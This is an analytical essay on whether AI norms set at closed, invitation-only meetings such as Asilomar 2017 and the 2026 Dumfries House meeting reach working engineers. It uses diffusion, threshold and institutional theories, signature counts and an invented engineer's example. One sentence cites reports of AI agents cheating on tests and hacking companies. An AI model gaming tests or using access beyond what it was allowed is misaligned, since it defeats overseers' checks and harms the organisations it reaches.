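# Do Norms Set in Closed Expert Meetings Reach Ordinary AI Practitioners?

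## Closed expert meetings and what it means to adopt their norms

A closed expert meeting is an invitation-only meeting that issues norms for people who did not attend. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a field should act, whether or not anyone has written it down or enforces it. There has been a steady series of such meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and produced the Asilomar AI Principles. Most of the engineers and data scientists who build AI systems have never attended one, and it is unclear how far the resulting norms reach them.

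A recent example of this process is the private meeting that King Charles III hosted in September 2026 at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026), citing a Politico report, put the guest list at about 30 senior figures from the AI industry and noted that nobody had announced the event. The organiser was the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs. It developed a text in further confidential talks and published the resulting ten principles on 4 December (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them as saying that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that society should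 share the benefits and burdens fairly. The contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

### Why organisers restrict attendance

Organisers most readily justify closed meetings as a way to encourage candour. Many use a rule from the London think tank Chatham House, under which participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal who said it or who else was in the room. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide to events at the American research institute Resources for the Future, presents the rule as a way to get more candid information. Wilton Park, another British convener, asks people to speak in a personal capacity and off the record, and its *Event format* gives frank discussion as the aim. Ditchley Foundation's *September conference*, the notice for a 2025 meeting on the Indo-Pacific, extends the confidentiality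 to conversations outside the formal sessions.

The idea is that an executive can admit a doubt about the company's own product without it appearing in the next day's newspaper. That seems reasonable, but outsiders may learn only which arguments came up, not who made them. An engineer who reads the finished principles cannot tell whether a safety researcher or a chip vendor softened a given sentence.

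Small groups can also work at a pace that a legislature that has to hear from everyone affected can rarely match. Ditchley went from first meeting to published text in under three months. In Athens in 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, gathered selected experts for several hours to discuss "red lines", meaning thresholds of unacceptable risk, and how to prepare for AI incidents. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes how the organisation's staff then transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussions.

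The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2017 meeting. On its *Asilomar AI Principles* page, it defends "invite-only" conferences of AI experts as a way to improve coordination and common understanding. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to this exclusivity. They argue that the format, which goes back to a 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, lets people who develop a technology and stand to profit from it define the terms of public debate, which regulators and the public then receive. Their complaint is about democracy rather than engineering practice, but an engineer who was not invited is in much the same position as the public, receiving norms that others have set.

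The expertise need not be technical. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, community and thought leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. They included church leaders and trade unionists, and according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. These guests mostly offered their standing with large constituencies.

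### What the meetings produce

Closed expert meetings usually produce a set of principles, which is a written list of general aims, such as fairness or safety, that does not specify which actions satisfy them. Ditchley offers the Dumfries House text as a set of values and limits for judging choices, and does not want it to prescribe a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and added that "it is on us to turn these principles into responsible practice". He also mentioned clear accountability at each stage of a system's life, testing, monitoring and the means to intervene. Turning the principles into practice is the harder half of the job, and it is left to engineers, very few of whom were at Dumfries House.

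Some lists come closer to instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), which followed an expert meeting in Singapore in May 2026, sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that can act on other software as well as produce text. One is "least privilege", the security practice of giving a system only the access its task requires. Another is "interruptibility", which means that an operator can stop the agent while it runs. An engineer could probably check a small system against least privilege in an afternoon. It is much less clear how to check it against the aim that AI should serve people and the environment. To measure adoption of such a broad principle, a researcher must first pick a concrete action to stand for it, and two researchers who pick different actions may get different answers.

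Other meetings end in a joint statement. In October 2023, scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere met at Ditchley Park for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety and jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023).

A few outputs also demand a halt to some AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of the New Orleans meeting, is mostly a list of principles, but it also demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. Blue and Hogan treat the pause as a regular part of the Asilomar format. They point to the Institute's open letter of March 2023, which cited the Asilomar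 AI Principles in asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

Some of these outputs are more useful than others for studying adoption. A data scientist at a supermarket chain is in no position to follow or break a ban on superintelligence, and a statement addressed to governments gives them nothing to act on. Principles do apply to that job, if only loosely.

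### Four sources of norms

Engineers can get their norms from several sources, and closed meetings have the least power to bind them. The participants have no authority over people who did not attend, so someone who ignores the Dumfries House Principles loses nothing.

A professional society has somewhat more power to enforce its norms than a closed meeting does. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, publishes a code of ethics, meaning rules of conduct that a society or an employer issues for its members or staff. A society can discipline or expel a member who breaks its code. But in most countries a software engineer can work without a licence or membership of any society, so expulsion harms an engineer's career far less than losing a medical licence harms a doctor's.

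Employers have the most direct control over practitioners. A company can require a check before any model is released, and it decides whom to promote or dismiss, but its rules apply only to its own staff.

Governments can bind every company in their territory and fine those that disobey, though the duty usually falls on the company, and engineers receive it as an instruction from their managers. Lawmakers' statements about a law, unlike the law itself, bind nobody. One such statement is the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), in which the sponsors of several American state laws on the most capable AI models cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

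Norms also move between these sources. For example, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations of the closed 1975 Asilomar meeting into conditions for research funding.

### Who counts as an ordinary practitioner

A practitioner is someone who builds, tests or deploys AI systems as a job. The word covers the analyst who fits a credit model at a bank and the contractor who connects a chatbot to a hospital's booking system. It leaves out the leading researchers and executives whom organisers usually invite to closed expert meetings.

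Signatories differ greatly from ordinary practitioners. Those in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. People like these often helped write the text they signed, so they certainly know about it and almost certainly agree with it. They can also act on it, since a chief scientist can redirect a team, whereas most engineers work on tasks that someone else has prioritized. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign, or never saw it.

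"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, is a less clear-cut case. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, though they did not ask for an actual pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from employees of the leading AI laboratories, and many of the signers may well be ordinary engineers. But the statement came from staff, not from a closed meeting. Because the signers chose themselves and work at a handful of unusual companies, their views are weak evidence about practitioners elsewhere, such as an analyst at a bank.

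### Four stages of adoption

"Adoption" can mean four things, and a person can stop at any of them. Ines, an invented engineer, maintains an AI agent that settles claims at a travel insurer. The norm in this example is the Dumfries House principle that humans stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The action that represents it, also invented, is having a named employee approve every refusal of a claim above £5,000.

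*Awareness* is knowing that a particular norm or document exists. Ines is aware of the King's AI principles because she remembers a headline about them, though she did not read on. Knowing only that people argue about human oversight of AI would not count as awareness, because that is a topic rather than a particular norm.

*Agreement* means accepting that the norm is right. Suppose Ines reads the ten principles and finds the one on accountability obviously correct, but her team's target is claims settled per hour, and she leaves the agent as it is.

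*Reported adoption* is a practitioner's own statement that they follow the norm. For example, Ines ticks a box in a survey to confirm that humans are accountable for her system's decisions. Her answer is honest, because the dashboard lists a colleague as the responsible person. But the agent still refuses large claims overnight, and nobody reviews those refusals.

*Measured adoption* is a change in behaviour that shows up in records, code or published work, not only in self-report. Here Ines adds the approval step, and large refusals in the claims log start to carry an employee's name after a certain date. An auditor could find the change without speaking to Ines.

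People skip steps, although the order is natural. Ines might report adopting the principle because her manager expects it, even if she doesn't agree with it. If the insurer had required approvals since long before the meeting, the log would match the principle perfectly, but nothing would have changed, so there would be no adoption to measure.

### The attribution problem

Suppose the approvals do appear in the log, some months after Ditchley published the principles. The meeting may not be the reason. A new law might require human review of automated refusals, or the insurer's lawyers might have insisted on it after a customer sued. Or Ines may have watched her father fight a refusal that nobody could explain to him, and decided that her own system would never do that to anyone. In all three cases her behaviour fits the principle, but she may never have heard of Dumfries House. The attribution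 problem is that we can't tell where behaviour came from just by seeing that it fits a norm.

The problem is severe for AI because many bodies ask for the same things. Human oversight is also one of the ten Singapore principles, and human control is the first heading of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so two other gatherings in 2026 alone asked for something close to what Ines did. Casper and Mindermann's report lists each of its principles alongside government frameworks from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and alongside existing industry practices. That helps an engineer, but it also shows how many sources could lead someone to write the same line of code. Blue and Hogan name more statements, including the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI and the European Union expert group's guidelines.

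A meeting can affect practitioners who have never heard of it. If the talks at Dumfries House persuaded a regulator to write the law that Ines obeys, the meeting changed her work. Establishing this would require finding out whether the law would have existed in that form without the meeting.

Several kinds of evidence help to separate the causes, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- **Dated records** from before and after publication can rule a meeting out, since a change that came first cannot be its effect. They are poor at ruling it in. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) notes that the British prime minister had warned lawmakers about AI only days before the principles appeared. A change in British companies in 2027 could follow from either event.
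- **Comparison groups** do better. Imagine that human approval of large refusals rises from 40% to 70% at insurers where the principles circulated, and from 40% to 65% at insurers under the same law where they did not. The law and the general mood then account for 25 points of the rise, and at most 5 are left for the principles. Even those 5 depend on the two groups having been on the same path beforehand, and companies that circulate ethical principles may have been more careful all along.
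- **Distinctive content** helps where a text asks for something that no law or employer asks for. Such content is hard to find. The attention to the environment in the Dumfries House text looks like a candidate, but the Royal Academy of Engineering published its own guide to sustainable AI adoption in the same week.
- **A paper trail**, such as a design document or a draft policy that cites the principles, can show the route a norm took into a company. It can also be decoration that somebody added after the decision.
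- **Interviews** can bring out personal conviction, which leaves few other traces. The interviewer has to ask why Ines added the approval step before mentioning any document, because people readily agree that they were following a respectable text once they hear its name.
- **Random assignment** is the cleanest test. A researcher gives the principles to some engineers and not to others, by lot, and compares what they then do. Law, employer and conviction should be about equal in the two groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from reading the text. The experiment does not capture what a meeting achieves through regulators and managers, which for someone like Ines may be most of its effect.

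## Theories of how a norm spreads from a small group to a profession

A norm from a closed meeting could reach Ines, the invented engineer at the travel insurer, in several ways. A colleague might show her the approval step, a regulator might require it, or her company might announce the principle and change nothing. Social scientists developed theories about each of these routes by studying villages, governments, schools and hospitals, so any prediction about AI meetings is an inference from those settings.

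### Spread between colleagues

The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known account in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). In his account, a person hears of a new practice, forms a view of it, decides whether to adopt it, and later keeps or drops it. News coverage is often enough to make people aware of a practice, but their decision depends more on conversation, especially with people who resemble them. Rogers therefore emphasized opinion leaders, the members of a group whose example the rest tend to follow. Medical researchers later tested this idea in a trial. Practices also spread faster when people can try them on a small scale and see the results.

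On this account, a meeting with a royal guest list should make a norm widely known but not widely adopted. News of the meeting spreads easily, but an analyst at a bank has little in common with a chief executive and will probably wait to see what a respected colleague does. Adoption also depends on whether people can try the norm on a small scale. A team can try least privilege on a single agent and see what breaks, but there is no obvious small trial of the aim that society should share the benefits of AI fairly.

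### Why early endorsers are a poor guide

Rogers's account doesn't settle how many early adopters are needed before everyone else follows. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that there may be no general answer. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do.

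Suppose 100 engineers are each deciding whether to add a human approval step like Ines's. The step slows the work, which is a bigger disadvantage when few others have it. Each engineer's threshold is the number of others who must have the step before that engineer will add it. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one engineer at each. The engineer with threshold 0 adds the step whatever anyone else does, which is enough for the engineer with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have the step.

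If the engineer with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had threshold 2 instead, the engineer with threshold 0 would still adopt, but adoption would stop there because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let F(n) be the number of engineers whose threshold is n or lower, and r(t) the number who have adopted by round t, with r(0) = 0. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and adoption stops at the first r for which F(r) = r. In the original group, F(n) = n + 1 for every n from 0 to 99, so one more engineer adopts each round until 100 have adopted. In the altered group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so adoption stops after one engineer.

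After the first round, both groups have one adopter. A researcher who counted early endorsers would record the same figure for a group about to adopt completely and for one in which adoption has already stopped. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to know whether anyone else will adopt once one person has. Signatures on the output of a closed meeting are especially uninformative about the engineers who decide next, because many signers helped write the text and so presumably have thresholds close to 0.

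More signatures could still help if engineers count the signatories among the people they are watching. Granovetter allows some people to count more than others. Suppose someone will act once half of a crowd of 100 has acted, and only 48 have. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have acted. If friends count double, the person in effect sees 63 adopters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. Inside a company, the extra weight probably goes to the engineers at the next desks, and a famous signatory may not count at all.

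Several other results make early numbers hard to read:

- **Average willingness** can mislead. Granovetter gave 100 people bell-shaped thresholds with a mean of 25. With a small spread, about six people at most ended up acting. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the total jumped to nearly 100, although the mean was the same.
- **Chance** can separate similar companies. If each company draws 100 engineers at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half of the companies will end up with one adopter or none. One firm may take up a norm that its neighbour ignores without any difference in culture to explain it.
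- **Hidden adopters** can't influence anyone. Much AI work happens inside private systems, so engineers may be waiting for a number that their colleagues have already passed.

A person's threshold for joining in is also different from their opinion of the behavior. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing was wrong but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. An engineer can be in the reverse position, convinced the approval step is right but unwilling to be the first to add it.

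The evidence for the model is encouraging but limited. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tested it on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. The threshold model predicted the outcomes far better than standard methods, but only when the women's known characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds. Some of those characteristics could not have been known before the period of the study, which weakens the result. The model also adds little where most people's choices don't depend on other people's. An engineer whose employer has ordered the approval step doesn't decide by watching colleagues, and such orders may well be the usual case in AI work.

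### Spread through people in power

A norm can spread regardless of engineers' opinions. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy, described how experts influence governments through what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials who face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock, ask these experts for advice. The experts' view of the causes narrows the options that officials consider. Some experts then take posts in ministries and agencies, where their view becomes routine.

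This is a fairly hopeful theory for closed meetings, because it explains how they could change engineers' work through a regulator.

But many AI meetings don't look like epistemic communities. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would leave the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. A company that sells chips is unlikely to do that. The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety come closer, while the church leaders and trade unionists in New Orleans look more like a political coalition. Haas also warned that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome.

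Haas did not restrict the idea of epistemic communities to natural scientists, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI. They expected machine learning researchers to shape the rules for AI much as earlier expert communities shaped those for nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals.

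Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give imitation a larger role and describe a norm's "life cycle" in three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others should behave, persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. Once enough governments have joined, the norm cascades, and others adopt it without pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the third stage, which many norms never reach, the norm is so ordinary that hardly anyone discusses it.

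Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next 20 years. The campaign against land mines also grew rapidly after about a third of states had joined. They conclude that tipping rarely happens before that point.

There is little basis for looking for the same one-third threshold among engineers or AI companies. The figure describes states, and both of these campaigns succeeded, so they don't show how many norms reached a third and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Granovetter's arithmetic suggests that a cascade can start or stop at almost any number of participants.

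Their point about *critical* states applies better to AI. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support for a ban mattered more than that of a country that had none. By this standard, a closed meeting of large AI companies has an advantage. Many smaller firms build on those companies' models and chips, so if the large companies changed their products to fit a norm, many engineers would follow it without having decided to.

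The history of women's suffrage suggests that, before a tipping point, a norm is adopted only where insiders push for it. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. In AI, the insiders would be engineers or managers who campaign within their own company. Finnemore and Sikkink add that an emerging norm usually has to become part of formal rules, which clarify what counts as a violation, and that professional training helps turn it into a habit. Closed meetings that produce only general principles neither define violations nor make the norm habitual.

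### Adoption on paper

A company can accept a norm while its engineers carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why this can last. Organisations need outside approval as well as efficient work, so they adopt the policies, job titles and departments that outsiders expect. But general rules often fit particular tasks badly, and strict enforcement would slow the work or expose the misfit. The organisation therefore lets daily work depart from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and avoids inspections that would reveal the gap. One of their examples is the "No Smoking" sign, which protects a firm from a charge of negligence whether or not anybody enforces it.

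Ines's dashboard, which names a colleague who reviews nothing, is a small example of this. If Meyer and Rowan are right, closed meetings should produce many company statements and ethics boards, sincere reports of compliance, and little change in the logs. Famous participants might make this worse. Meyer and Rowan list endorsements by important people among the external signs of worth that organisations collect, and a royal connection gives a company more reason to display a text without giving it more reason to act on it.

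They don't regard decoupling as fraud, because staff often act in good faith and make things work informally. They also expect less of it where outsiders can easily judge the output. Interruptibility should therefore be harder to decouple than fairness, since someone can test it by trying to stop the agent. The 1977 paper illustrates its argument but doesn't test it. Evidence against it would be companies that published AI principles, opened their records to inspectors, and turned out to have changed their work.

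### A code as an agreement among practitioners

The philosopher Michael Davis (2009) argues in *Thinking Like an Engineer* that a code of ethics is central to advising engineers, judging their conduct and understanding engineering as a profession. The essay's opening, reprinted in Cleveland State University's online textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, describes the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. Robert Lund, who was in charge of engineering at the company that made the shuttle's boosters, advised against the launch, then gave way after his boss told him to think like a manager.

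Davis argues that a shared code makes it easier for engineers to refuse an employer. An employer can replace one engineer who refuses with a more obliging one. If engineers can rely on each other to keep the same code, the employer will struggle to find a replacement who will comply, and refusing becomes less risky for everybody. In Granovetter's terms, the code lets engineers count on other adopters in advance.

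Davis's encyclopedia article *ethics and engineering* gives the profession's standard answer to engineers who object that they never agreed to the code: "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer." Byrne (2000), in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, a review of Davis's book of the same name, objects that judging engineering largely by its codes leads to conflicting results.

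Taking a job as a data scientist does not commit anyone to the Dumfries House Principles, so a data scientist who refused an order because of them could not count on another to refuse as well. Davis's account therefore implies that a closed meeting's text should have little influence on practitioners until a professional society adds it to its code. Even then, it should influence only people who think of themselves as members of that profession.

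### The argument from participation

Many people suspect that closed meetings fail for a simpler reason, which is that people follow rules they helped to write. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- People comply better with a rule if they had a part in writing it.
- Ordinary practitioners have no part in writing the norms of closed meetings.
- Nothing else about those norms makes up for the loss.

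If all three claims are true, practitioners comply less with norms set in closed meetings than they would if they took part in setting them. Evidence could refute any of the three.

The claim that authorship improves compliance is hard to test, because people who volunteer to write a rule usually like it already. They may also write a rule that suits their work better, in which case the wording would explain the better compliance. A fair test would randomly choose some engineering teams to write a rule about refused claims and give the same text to other teams. If the claims logs of both groups then changed equally, authorship would have made no difference.

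Even a positive result would not be quite enough. A whole profession can't draft a document together, so for most practitioners, being represented by someone like them or commenting on a draft would have to be sufficient. It is quite possible that having a representative in the room has no effect on practitioners, even if writing a rule themselves would have a strong one.

Attendance lists and consultation records are the evidence for whether practitioners had a part in setting a norm. They seem to have had no part at Dumfries House. They would have had one if a meeting had sent its draft to working engineers and changed the text in response.

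Davis gives the argument for letting more people draft norms less support than one might expect. Most engineers today inherited their codes and became committed to them by joining the profession. If joining is enough, closed meetings lack a membership that practitioners could join, and letting more people draft would not create one.

The theory also has a moral version, close to the democratic objection that Blue and Hogan raise. It holds that people ought to have a say in the rules that govern them, a claim that compliance figures could not refute.

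### What can replace participation

The third premise, that nothing else makes up for the lack of participation, looks the weakest, because people follow many rules they did not help make. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, campaigned to protect the wounded and their medics after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, which led to the first Geneva Convention. Ordinary soldiers did not negotiate it, but Finnemore and Sikkink describe how the Red Cross persuaded commanders, helped states teach the rules to their troops and publicised violations. They don't report how often soldiers obeyed, so the case is better evidence that a norm can reach people who were absent from the negotiations than that it changed their behaviour.

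An intermediary with power over practitioners, such as an employer or a funder, may need to use it on only a few of them. In the example of the 100 engineers stuck at one adopter, if a manager orders any one of the other 99 to add the approval step, the two adopters are enough to bring in the engineers with threshold 2, and the rest of the group follows. Only one of the 100 acts on an order, and none of them needs to have helped write the rule. Real groups will rarely be so neatly balanced, but when people are mostly waiting for each other, compelling a few can lead many more to adopt.

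Prestige is a less reliable substitute. Haas treats it mainly as a way for experts to gain access to politicians. Its effect on practitioners depends on whom they respect. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences which organisations they would trust to shape AI in the public interest. Non-governmental scientific associations scored above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Facebook scored lowest of the American technology companies. The 524 respondents made up only 17% of those contacted, and they were not ordinary practitioners. If practitioners feel the same way, they would take the same principles more seriously from a scientific society than from a group of executives. Meyer and Rowan's warning also applies, since a company can use a text's prestige without changing its work.

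An organization with power over engineers can probably get them to follow a rule they didn't help write, if somebody checks their work. It is less clear whether they would follow it without checks. Engineers who think a rule is sensible have a reason to follow it unobserved, but those who are only obeying orders may not. Researchers could test this by stopping the checks and comparing teams that helped write the rule with teams that were only given it.

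### Expected evidence at each stage

The theories differ most on whether practitioners need to know of the norm and on how far to trust practitioners' reports that they follow it.

| Theory | Awareness | Agreement | Reported adoption | Measured adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Wide, through the news | Grows through respected colleagues | Follows agreement | Starts near opinion leaders, and with norms that are easy to try |
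| Haas | Unnecessary for engineers | Needed among officials | Engineers cite a law, not the meeting | Appears once officials write the norm into rules |
| Finnemore and Sikkink | Low at first, then widespread | Campaigners first; others may conform before they agree | Rises quickly after tipping | Slow, then fast, then habitual |
| Meyer and Rowan | High among managers | Public and general | High | Low, with little inspection |
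| Davis | Comes with entry to the profession | Comes with membership | Credible where a shared code exists | Survives pressure from employers if colleagues also keep the code |

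## Signatures, endorsements and citations of the Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are nearly ten years old, so they have had time to spread by any of the routes these theories describe. The public record of their uptake consists of about 5,700 signatures, a resolution of the California Legislature, and references in other documents. Unlike most evidence on this subject, all of it directly concerns a closed expert meeting, but very little of it concerns practitioners.

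### Drafting and voting

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps to reduce it to a set of principles. They then surveyed the invited guests, who suggested changes and additions, and took a heavily revised list to the meeting.

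At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list and gave detailed comments. The discussions produced some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants whether they supported each version, and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them.

Approval by 90% is a high threshold for a single principle, but it doesn't show that 90% of the participants accepted all 23, because different people could object to different principles. If 150 people voted, which is close to the actual attendance, each principle could have had up to 15 opponents. If nobody objected twice, all 150 could have objected to one of just ten principles, although such an extreme split is unlikely.

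Signatories had reservations too. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. "Yet this principle bothers me," he added, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and so distracted from nearer problems such as job losses.

Five of the principles concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues such as superintelligence. Engineers could act on some of them. For example, a team that keeps good logs can help with "failure transparency", the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm.

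Compliance is much harder to define for principle 16, under which humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The travel insurer that employs Ines chose to let its agent refuse large claims overnight, so it arguably complies already. An insurer that made an employee approve every refusal would also comply, so a researcher couldn't tell from the claims log whether either company had adopted the principle.

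In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and an organiser, told the site that the vagueness of the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", was a strength at such an early stage: "We hope people will interpret it in many ways."

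### Attendance and openness

Published attendance figures range from more than 100 to over 1,000. The higher figure, from Blue and Hogan, is almost certainly wrong. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the organisers' page about the event, lists 141 people in the group photograph, one of them unidentified, and 16 others who missed the photograph. That makes 157, including some of the organisers' own staff. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (IIIM, 2017), an account by an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives 150. About 150 is therefore a safe figure, and "more than 100" is correct but imprecise.

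The drafting was closed. Guests came by invitation and under an informal confidentiality agreement, so the organisers posted talks only with the speaker's approval. The guests included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eric Schmidt of Google and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Few people on the guest list look like practitioners in the sense used here.

The process was fairly open after the meeting. The organisers put nearly all the talks online, invited discussion of each principle and let anybody add a signature. An engineer who had not been at Asilomar could watch the debates and endorse the principles, but could not change the text.

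### The signatures

Soon after the principles were published, Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 signatories, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) put the number of researchers at more than 1,200 in March 2018. The legislature's second resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), put the total at 5,720 signatories, made up of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others.

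Nearly half of the researchers who had signed by 2023 did so within weeks of publication. The Future of Life Institute still invites signatures, but the total it shows has remained at 5,720 since June 2023. Either almost nobody has signed since then or the Institute has stopped updating the count. Either way, the figures do not look like the accelerating cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

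Whether 1,797 is a large number depends on the size of the field, and estimates from the time vary enormously. The Canadian company Element AI counted 22,064 people with PhDs who could work on AI research and applications, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, writes that the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent estimated the global pool of AI talent at about 300,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the AI company Diffbot's figure of over 700,000 people skilled in machine learning, and attributes the spread in estimates to differences in definition and measurement.

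| Estimate of the field | Size | Share if 1,200 researchers signed (March 2018) | Share if 1,797 signed (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with PhDs able to work on AI (Element AI) | 22,064 | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Researchers and practitioners (Tencent) | 300,000 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| People skilled in machine learning (Diffbot) | 700,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The 2018 shares are fairer because the field grew between 2018 and 2023 while the estimates of its size stayed the same. Tencent's estimate is the most useful of the three for a question about practitioners, since it is meant to include them. Even if all 5,720 signatories had been practitioners, they would have made up less than 2% of that pool.

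Most engineers may never have seen the principles, so the low share is not evidence that they rejected the text. The Institute divided its signatories only into AI and robotics researchers and everyone else, so the totals don't show how many signatories built or deployed AI systems for a living.

### California's resolutions

The California Legislature gave the principles their most prominent official endorsement in *ACR 215* (2018), which had 73 sponsors. It passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar meeting, called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind". By "adopted" it evidently meant endorsed, since it then named prominent signatories and acknowledged that the principles established no enforceable policies.

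The resolution quotes all 23 principles and expresses support for them as guiding values for AI development and public policy. Its only instruction is for the chief clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the resolution's author, so it required nothing of companies, state agencies or engineers.

Five years later the Assembly passed an almost identical resolution by 74 votes to 0, but it failed after the Senate sent it to a committee. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis of the second resolution by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no organisation as supporting or opposing it, and companies seldom lobby over a text that costs them nothing.

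The analysis is also a small test of Haas's theory that experts change practice through officials. It suggested that the principles could help if lawmakers used them in making policy. It listed several California bills on automated decisions, but did not connect any of them to the principles or name a law that the 2018 resolution had influenced. A short committee paper is not a thorough search for influence, but if that resolution had led to a law, its supporters would have had good reason to mention it here.

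### Comparisons with other guidelines

Two reviews of AI ethics documents included the Asilomar AI Principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, compared 84 documents and found five themes in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes. Blue and Hogan cite Fjeld and colleagues for the view that Asilomar was among the first public sets of AI principles and set the agenda for later ones. The Future of Life Institute also calls the principles "formative" for many later efforts.

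The dates are consistent with the Asilomar principles having influenced later guidelines, but the similarities could also come from shared sources. The organisers built their list from earlier reports, which anyone writing a guideline in 2018 or 2019 could also have read. Gizmodo mentions previous attempts by the standards body of the engineering association IEEE, a Stanford University committee and the White House. Different groups may also have independently thought of principles as obvious as safety and transparency.

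Shared wording is better evidence of influence than shared themes. *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely American voters on the principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, asked about the statement that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The wording is clearly taken from the opening of Asilomar principle 16, which it matches almost word for word. But the Future of Life Institute organised both the Asilomar meeting and the one behind the declaration, and it also issued the 2023 pause letter that cites the principles. These examples show an organisation reusing its own work, which is much weaker evidence than adoption by an unconnected group.

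### From endorsement to practice

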